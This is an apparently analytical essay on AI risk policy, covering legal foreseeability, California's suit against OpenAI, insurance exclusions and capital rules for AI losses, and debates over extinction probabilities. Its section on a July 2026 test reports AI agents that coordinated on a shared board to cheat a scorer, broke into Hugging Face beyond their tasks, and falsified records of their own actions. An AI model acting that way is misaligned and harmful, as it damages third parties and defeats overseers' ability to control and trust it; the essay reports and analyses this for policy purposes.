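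Foreseeability suits threats that nobody can quantify, because a person can anticipate a kind of accident without knowing how often it will happen. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. Once one company's agents have broken out of a test, every other developer has reason to expect that its own might, and will find it much harder to claim surprise if they do, even though the probability may not have risen.

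The foreseeability test has a serious weakness because people can make almost any event look foreseeable by describing it generally enough, or unforeseeable by adding detail. By 2026 it was easy to anticipate that an AI agent would get out of a test and attack someone, but hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would use their own message board to organise a joint attack. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than its exact course, but they still have to decide how broadly to define that kind of harm.

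The other weakness is hindsight, because a judge in a lawsuit already knows what happened, while a developer listing threats under SB 53 has to look ahead. British MPs also had hindsight when they asked why officials had dropped volcanic ash from their list of risks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of how well its models could hack. To measure their ability accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the open internet and from one another.

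Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, and that some agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents began looking for ways to cheat, discovered other agents running at the same time and set up a shared message board.

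About 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. On 11 July this work grew into an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

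The agents broke into another company, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The agents also studied how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all of them minor. This matters for any developer that plans to detect loss of control by reading what its models write.

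KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the attackers had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning, so their account of the motive is probably better.

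Their investigation also has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 July. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but they said they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

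Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could not reliably direct agents whose attack it did not know about, so the incident fits the European wording fairly well. It does not meet the stricter definition by Bengio and colleagues, because most of the activity died down within days as the agents' runs ended.

### Why California's AI law did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

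The exclusion is less clear than that account suggests. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It makes an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception. A lawyer could argue that the exception does not cover agents that falsified their records during OpenAI's test, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

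Under KQED's reading, an agent can do nearly everything the legislature worried about, including evading its developer and attacking another company by itself, without triggering a report, so long as nobody gets hurt. The damage at Hugging Face was far less than $1 billion. A high severity threshold makes sense for deciding which risks deserve the strictest safeguards, but it works badly for collecting evidence, because near misses are the best source of information about disasters that haven't happened.

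Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, softened the bill to get it past industry opposition and secure the governor's signature. He told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained.

### What California accuses OpenAI of

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are both much older than SB 53 and do not require 50 casualties.

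Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled people by assuring them that such tests were secure and closely watched. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and objects to accounts of it that evoke "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. California is unusual in treating this instance of loss of control as ordinary carelessness by a company with a hazardous product. Researchers have argued for years over whether loss of control is too exotic to plan for.

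As evidence, the state says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and removed their safeguards anyway. It also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. This last allegation is the strongest if the state can prove it, because it concerns these agents in this environment. Wijk and colleagues can do little to confirm it, since they barely examined what happened before 7 July.

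According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger number is good evidence of a continuing problem, but only the incidents OpenAI knew about before the July attack are evidence that it should have foreseen the attack.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes some evidence with the same limit. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A discovery in October can't show what OpenAI should have expected in July, but it may help persuade a judge that the danger continues and the court should order changes.

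Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the practices, give up the profits it made from them and pay back money it obtained improperly. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations if it based the count on the number of people the company had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

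OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behaviour. He said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply may help the company argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent these incidents. It is less helpful for arguing that they were unforeseeable, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI could have expected to meet it.

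People close to OpenAI had considered this kind of event. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED that the job had included considering what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure they were using. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI, it wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

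### Whether a company's own list can count against it

OpenAI had also named cyber attacks in both its frameworks. The newer one, published two months before the break-in, also lists loss of control among its "foreseeable and material" risks. OpenAI took that phrase from SB 53, so arguing in a Californian court that such behaviour was unforeseeable would be awkward for the company.

In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state relies on OpenAI's warnings and its alleged failure to follow its own "internal policies", without naming either framework. A court could still consider the frameworks, since judges generally allow a party's own published statements as evidence against it. They would show that OpenAI knew of this kind of danger, but would be weaker evidence that it should have expected an attack from these models in July. A company may list a threat to be ready for it in a few years,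 and OpenAI has said that it underestimated the model that escaped.

The severity thresholds in the frameworks don't help OpenAI much, because a company that has prepared for an agent to escape and cause a disaster can hardly be surprised when an escape causes a smaller loss. OpenAI could still point out that it had listed disasters with more than 50 deaths, while the break-in killed nobody.

Four nonprofit groups made a broader version of the argument when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court that November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own statements to show that the companies know their products are dangerous. These include a 2015 post in which Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence,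 and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". Such remarks show that executives were worried, but they don't identify a particular failure that anyone could have prevented. They are therefore weaker evidence of foresight than a framework that describes a threat and the safeguards against it.

If courts use these documents against the companies that wrote them, developers will have a reason to write less. SB 53 strengthens that incentive by making a company's published commitments enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released a model rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. The claim would have been harder to make against a company with a vaguer framework.

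California's evidence law may make the problem worse. Plaintiffs generally can't use safety measures that a company took after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. This rule exists so that companies won't be afraid to fix things. If it covers additions to a safety framework, as it plausibly does, a developer that adds a threat after an accident gets some protection that a developer that listed the threat beforehand does not.

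Leaving a threat out is also legally risky, because foreseeability depends partly on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, not only on what one company wrote down. By July 2026 Google DeepMind and Meta had both set levels for models that evade oversight, and the European Code had named loss of control a year earlier. A company that omitted the threat would have had to explain why it missed what its rivals and regulators had identified. A detailed entry can also help a company in court if it can show that it followed the precautions it described.

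This pressure works only for threats that somebody has already listed. If every major developer omits a threat and no law names it, a company accused of ignoring it can reply that the whole industry did the same. Seizure of power by a small group is nearly such a threat. The European Code mentions it only in general terms, as an example of what companies might look for, and no leading developer has given it an entry.

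## How insurers treat AI losses they cannot price

A court decides after an accident whether a company should have foreseen it, but an insurer has to judge the danger beforehand. The insurer decides separately which disasters it must be able to survive and which losses it will pay for, so it may be covering AI losses it has never thought about or refusing to cover losses it considers quite likely.

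### The 1-in-200 standard

Solvency UK, the British rules on insurers' finances, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 stress over one year (Hymans Robertson, *Under Pressure*, 2025). That means surviving all but the worst 0.5% of years.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of producing a $1 million claim in a given year. On average it will pay ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, like house fires in different towns, the total will rarely be far from that average. The chance of more than 19 claims is below 0.5%, so the 1-in-200 loss is about $19 million.

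The 1,000 customers might instead all rely on the same AI model, with claims arising only when it fails and harms all of them at once. If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, the average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Because 1% is more than 0.5%, the insurer must be able to pay the $1 billion.

| How claims arise | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 loss |
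|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 1% chance for each policy | $10 million | About $19 million |
| All together, with a 1% chance of a shared failure | $10 million | $1 billion |
| All together, with a 0.4% chance of a shared failure | $4 million | Zero |

When the chance of a shared failure drops to 0.4% a year, the failure falls entirely within the worst 0.5% of years, and no rule requires the insurer to set aside money for those years. The insurer would still owe $1 billion about once in 250 years, an average loss of $4 million a year.

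A real insurer sells other policies too, so the risk of the AI failure would raise its total capital requirement somewhat. That risk would use up most of the 0.5% allowance, so the insurer would have to hold enough capital to survive roughly a 1-in-1,000 year in the rest of its business. That amount is still likely to be far less than $1 billion.

In this example, the capital requirement jumps from zero to $1 billion when the estimated chance of a shared AI failure passes 0.5%. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so a small error in an insurer's model could determine whether it holds any capital against such a failure. Regulators sensibly stop at 0.5% because insurance would cost much more if every insurer had to survive a 1-in-10,000 year. But a single AI failure can still bankrupt an insurer that meets the standard.

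### Disaster scenarios without an AI failure

A regulator can avoid arguing about probabilities by telling insurers to assume that a disaster has happened and asking what it would cost them. Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, does this every year. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists 11 kinds of event for which every syndicate must estimate its losses. Nine are natural disasters (windstorms, earthquakes and a British flood), and the others are terrorism and cyber risks. None is an AI failure, although a cyber scenario might overlap with one.

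Under Lloyd's guidance, a syndicate with its own risk model must keep its estimated loss from each scenario on this list below 80% of a measure of its capital plus expected profit. The limit is 30% after reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. A syndicate that had sold too much cover in Florida would therefore have to sell less or buy more reinsurance, however unlikely it thought the hurricane was.

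Each syndicate must also define two scenarios of its own, for large losses that the other scenarios would miss. A syndicate could choose an AI failure, but outsiders can't see whether any has. The 80% and 30% limits don't apply to these two scenarios if the syndicate has its own model. Lloyd's had no return for collecting descriptions of these scenarios consistently until it introduced one for 2027. If many syndicates describe the same AI failure, Lloyd's will have a good reason to make that scenario compulsory for all syndicates.

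Lloyd's has also published research with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on systemic risks, covering unlikely events with very large effects. Lloyd's says this research does not replace or inform the compulsory scenarios, so a threat can appear in it without limiting what insurers may sell.

The British regulator's latest test came closer to AI. In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a three-week simulated crisis. The PRA says the participants made up more than 80% of the general insurance market it regulates. They had to respond to an earthquake on the American West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a British windstorm, European floods and a cyber attack (Seers and Tinson, 2026, *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*). A simulated fall in financial markets made the crisis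 worse.

In the test, AI was a tool for criminals, and no AI system failed or acted by itself. CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center*, a guide from a company that models cyber risk, quotes background text in which the regulator attributed part of a rise in cyber attacks to criminals' use of AI. In the simulated attack, criminals used AI to help them trick their way into a software supplier. They then put ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, into an ordinary software update sent to manufacturers.

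No participant in the stress test fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The fall in financial markets did the most damage, cutting insurers' capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of the losses from the insured disasters.

The cyber results suggest how insurers might cope with an AI scenario. Insurers' estimates of the cyber losses varied considerably because they had little history to draw on and relied on professional judgement. Several also lacked detailed information about the technology their customers depended on. To estimate the cost of a shared AI failure, they would need to know which customers use which model and for what, and they would have even less history to draw on.

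The regulator may not ask insurers about AI losses soon, because it has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029. Insurers objected to the combination of disasters in this test, even though each one had plenty of precedents. Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, told Seers and Tinson that such a build-up in so short a time was "very unlikely". Insurers could object more strongly to an AI failure that had never happened.

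The Bank of England describes the scenarios in its insurance tests as "severe but plausible", which is close to the reasonable worst-case scenario in Britain's risk register. It also expects insurers to look for events that could make them fail, so some may have studied AI failures privately.

Officials are considering AI for a different exercise, which covers the whole financial system. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reports that the current round includes a fall in the value of AI companies, and that the next might include turmoil caused by AI. Officials worry, among other things, that AI agents used in trading might all react to a shock in the same way and deepen it. By October 2026 they had not decided whether to include AI turmoil in the next round. Even if they do, a market crash scenario would test the value of insurers'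 investments more than the claims they might have to pay.

### The American exclusions of 2026

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, they have been able to add three optional ISO forms that exclude losses arising from generative AI. The table uses Verisk's descriptions of these forms, as given in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

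| Form | Cover it changes | Losses it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

General liability insurance protects a business that harms outsiders or their property. "Personal and advertising injury" includes wrongs such as libel. Products and completed operations coverage applies to harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

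Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the shop's insurer had added the exclusion CG 40 47 to its policy, the shop would have to pay her claim itself. If the insurer had added CG 40 48 instead, the policy would still cover her injury, but it would not cover a claim from a competitor the chatbot had libelled.

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition plainly includes chatbots and probably includes agents built on language models. It may not include a program that only scores loan applications, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

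As Verisk describes them, the ISO forms make no distinction between one injured customer and ten thousand. An insurer that feared only a single failure causing many claims at once could have kept covering isolated accidents and capped its total payments for AI. Some insurers do something like this with sub-limits, which cover AI losses up to a small part of the policy's overall limit. The ISO forms remove coverage for catastrophes, which insurers struggle to pool, and also for the ordinary accidents that they are good at pooling.

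More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, mostly using the ISO forms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, gives the fullest account of who has filed. It names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax Financial, among others.

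W.R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional mistakes, and the duties of people who manage money for others. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. CSIS objects that a claimant's lawyer could void a company's cover just by mentioning AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Courts have not yet issued a leading decision on how to interpret such wording.

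It is much harder to find out how often insurers use these exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April 2026, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites, but insurers may not use the exclusions they have permission to use. AIG obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said the answer might not be clear until policies come up for renewal. She also said an insurer with a very broad exclusion could lose customers to its rivals.

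No one has shown that insurers have retreated as far as some other figures suggest. Before the forms took effect, a founder of Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. He had an interest in that outcome, since the exclusions create demand for his product. CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked "Excluded". Many of those combinations were probably never covered, even for losses that didn't involve AI. For example, companies don't buy product liability insurance to cover employment discrimination.

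### Why insurers exclude threats they take seriously

An insurer that excludes a threat may still think it is real, since it would have little reason to exclude losses it thought were imaginary. When AIG asked regulators for its exclusion, it told them that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time". Most insurers in a late 2024 Verisk survey expected generative AI to lead to product liability claims within two years (Musselwhite, 2025, *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions*).

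In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine conditions that insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. Among other things, losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be bearable, insurers should be able to estimate how often losses occur and what they cost, and customers should not know far more than the insurer does. None of the nine requires proof that the harm will happen, and a risk can fail them because it is too common, too large or too well hidden from the insurer.

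The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied these conditions to generative AI in October 2025. CSIS reports that AI failed three of them outright, had trouble meeting five and met one. The failed conditions included those on the size of the largest possible loss and the gap between what customers and insurers know.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insuring more customers does not spread this risk the way it does for house fires, because each new customer who uses the same model would add to the loss from a single mistake.

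Insurers often can't tell which AI systems a customer uses or whether staff check the results. A careful company and a reckless one may therefore pay the same premium, which makes the insurance a better deal for the reckless one. The problem is worse with frontier models that only selected organisations may use. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate these models and so had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

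Past losses don't give insurers a reliable average either. In two cases involving generative AI, a chatbot's wrong advice cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and a deepfake fraud cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. An insurer with only a few such cases has no good way to predict the next one.

These exclusions don't show that insurers think an AI catastrophe is likely, because they also apply to everyday lawsuits, which alone might justify them. Gallagher's widely quoted figures show American lawsuits over generative AI growing by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though there were few such cases at the start. Carrier Management notes that the underlying data come from Testudo. Filing an exclusion also cost an insurer very little once Verisk had written standard forms. A filing is therefore good evidence that an insurer sees some danger in AI, but weak evidence of how much danger it sees.

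### Exclusions before losses

Insurers acted before AI had cost them much. In December 2025 the research firm Evercore ISI found no sign of insurance claims over harmful output from language models, according to Musselwhite. By May 2026 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey could cite some AI claims that insurers were paying under existing policies. Anthropic covered the largest known bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, with its own funds.

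Unlike insurers, British officials have found it easiest to add a risk to the register after seeing an example of it. The difference comes largely from the consequences of a mistake. An insurer that excludes a harmless threat loses some premiums, but one that accidentally covers a catastrophe affecting many policyholders at once could go bankrupt, so even weak evidence makes exclusion worthwhile. A government department that adds a threat to its list takes on work and gets little credit if nothing happens, so it has a reason to wait for stronger evidence. In both cases, the public bears much of the risk if the organisation is wrong.

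Terrorism is the clearest example of how insurers can refuse to cover a threat that nobody considers speculative. IRA bombs damaged London's financial district in April 1992 and April 1993, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism against commercial property in Britain. The government helped set up Pool Re, a mutual fund with state support, so that owners could still insure buildings in central London. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares catastrophic losses with insurers. A Senate committee voted to renew the programme in September 2026.

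Insurers in both countries had just seen terrorist attacks and could no longer doubt the threat. They still could not bear the largest losses alone. Terrorism is also one of the compulsory scenarios at Lloyd's, so insurers can plan their capital for a threat while governments help pay for the worst losses.

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI. Old policies didn't mention computers, so businesses and insurers often discovered only after an attack whether it was covered. Insurers call this silent cover. The drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya, destructive software that spread worldwide in 2017. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

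In July 2019 Lloyd's told its syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, and phased in the rule from January 2020. CSIS wants American regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. Some insurers would then exclude AI, but their customers would at least know that before they had a loss.

Much AI cover is still "silent", meaning that policies cover AI losses without mentioning them. In a July 2026 report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurance business, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that had not been priced for it. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, insurers have the most reason to test how an AI failure affecting many customers at once would hit them now, before exclusions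 spread. Once most policies exclude AI, the same test would show small losses for insurers because their customers would bear the rest.

The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Insurers sold narrow policies with low limits in the late 1990s, removed cyber losses from general policies over the next two decades, and learned to price the new cover after large data breaches between 2013 and 2017. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to develop the same way, and they think worries about its insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted".

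CSIS doubts that the comparison holds, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software, whereas a defect in an AI model could hit all its users at once. This overstates the difference, since both the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the simulated attack in the British stress test spread through shared software. Cyber insurers have survived with some exposure to shared failures, which lends some support to Abraham and Sharkey. But insurers learned to price cyber risk from attacks that mostly hit one company at a time. They could likewise learn a lot about chatbot errors from many small AI claims, but very little about the chance that a widely used model fails for all its users at once.

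### Policies written for AI

Specialist insurers have begun to sell some of the cover that others are removing. The details below come from CSIS and Independent Agent.

| Provider | What the policy covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing below an agreed level, such as an error rate | Munich Re and the customer must agree on how to measure performance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
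| AIUC | AI agents that meet its AIUC-1 standard | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over AI output, including injury, property damage and copyright | At its launch, no cover for companies that develop or modify models |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, some copyright claims and breaches of EU rules | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

These products show that insurers can price some AI losses if they define them narrowly. Munich Re can test a mortgage-screening tool, agree on an acceptable error rate and pay if the tool does worse, without having to predict everything that could go wrong with AI. This approach would not work for a model that escapes its operators' control, because nobody has a record of how often that happens in normal use or what it costs.

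Low limits cap an insurer's loss from any one customer, but they give much less protection against a failure that affects many customers at once. If 40 customers each had $25 million of cover and used the same model, one defect could still produce $1 billion in claims. An insurer would have to limit the total cover it sold to users of any one model, just as Lloyd's limits what a syndicate can lose in a single hurricane. It would therefore need to know which model each customer used, and customers may change models several times during a one-year policy.

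AIUC tries to close the gap in knowledge by requiring its customers to meet AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. The voice AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. Outside evaluators test customers' agents every quarter. These tests can reveal whether a customer has set up an agent badly, and they give the customer a financial reason to fix it. They are less likely to find a flaw in an underlying model that many customers share, especially if the flaw appears only in unusual conditions.

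Cyber insurance gives reason for caution about such standards. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, and did little to make their customers more secure. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may even have helped finance the criminals. CSIS hopes that independent auditors would prevent a repeat with AI, but it recommends an auditing scheme developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored its research.

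The companies that build the largest models can buy cover for only a small part of what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover its own losses. A captive helps a company save for a bad year, but the money still comes from the company.

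The developers also pass risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that paid $5,000 in that period and lost $2 million when the model failed could recover at most $5,000 from OpenAI, apart from exceptions such as certain copyright claims. If the business's own insurer had excluded generative AI, the business would bear the rest of the loss.

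The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap in cover. Under many cyber policies, cover depends on what a "user" did, and some define a user as an employee or contractor. A company whose own AI agent did the damage might have no cover, even under a policy that never mentions AI. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for agents.

### Proposals for state backing

If insurers can't bear the largest AI losses, governments could agree to pay for them, as they do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. CSIS and the AIUC report both prefer the nuclear model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund, which the federal government backs.

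For AI, the AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses beyond that. With those figures, taxpayers would not pay for the $1 billion failure in the worked example. The government would pay only for a much larger loss, which AI companies would still have a financial reason to prevent.

This structure answers part of the main objection to state support, which is that companies take more risks when someone else will pay. The AIUC report warns that the American terrorism programme has worked as a subsidy. But its 37 authors include people from insurers, brokers and AI companies, all of which would benefit if the state took the extreme losses. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred, but that is true only of the payouts. A developer that expected the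 government to cover its worst mistakes might take more risks for years before a catastrophe happened.

The government would still have to estimate the risk to charge for a backstop, unless it provided the backstop for free. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but start it only after a national database of AI incidents has produced data on losses. The database would help estimate losses from frequent, moderate failures, but it might contain nothing about the extreme ones that the government would be covering.

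Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. An insurer with its own money at stake would have a strong reason to examine a developer's safety work. But if a law required $10 billion of cover and the market offered only $300 million, developers would need state support, a common fund or permission to insure themselves. A legislature could also set the requirement above what the market offers to stop companies from building models that nobody would insure.

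In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines for insuring priority technologies, including AI, and called for a national system of risk reserves. They want insurance to speed up adoption. Better cover for businesses could do that, but it would not necessarily make the technologies safer.

An AI scheme would also be harder to define than a nuclear one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, and a serious accident at one is easy to recognize. A faulty AI model might cause losses at thousands of companies over several months, and the companies might disagree about whether the model caused them.

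Congress would therefore have to decide in advance which AI disasters qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies the disasters. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary handles certification. CSIS suggests basing the definition on a category of failure in a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many products depend. A carelessly worded definition of failure could exclude attacks by agents that performed as well as their developer had hoped.

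## Arguments for and against counting threats that cannot be estimated

An insurer can exclude a threat it cannot price and leave the loss with the customer, but a government cannot avoid a national disaster that way. It has to decide whether to prepare for threats that nobody can estimate. Researchers disagree about this most sharply when the threat is a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Three ways to justify a probability

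In July 2024, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against using estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a forecaster has only three ways to defend such an estimate to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

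The forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers have records of thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic impact occurs without having seen one. Counting the times that AI agents have escaped control during testing doesn't allow a similar estimate, because nobody knows how the frequency of small escapes relates to the frequency of disastrous ones. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, while people mostly worry about future ones.

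The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
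| Specialist forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, unsupported by quantitative models.

They also argue that a good track record cannot show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. On an ordinary mix of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who exaggerates every rare danger could therefore have an excellent record.

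This example overstates the problem because the two forecasters predict different events, few of which are rare. If both predicted the same events, each with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough under the same scoring rule. A researcher could run that contest. The more serious objection is that AI threats lack similar past cases, and skill at predicting rare storms or bank failures might not carry over to them.

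Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should justify limits on what people may do, and that experts' guesses at a probability, such as 3%, are a poor justification. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Their argument therefore applies to burdensome measures based on these numbers, and leaves room for less burdensome preparation.

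Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions were likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, objected that this is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Englander thought policies should also work if the risk turned out to be high.

A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that written probabilities let people check later who was right. This is a good reason to forecast AI's progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support such forecasts. It doesn't help with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

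### The costs of a crowded list

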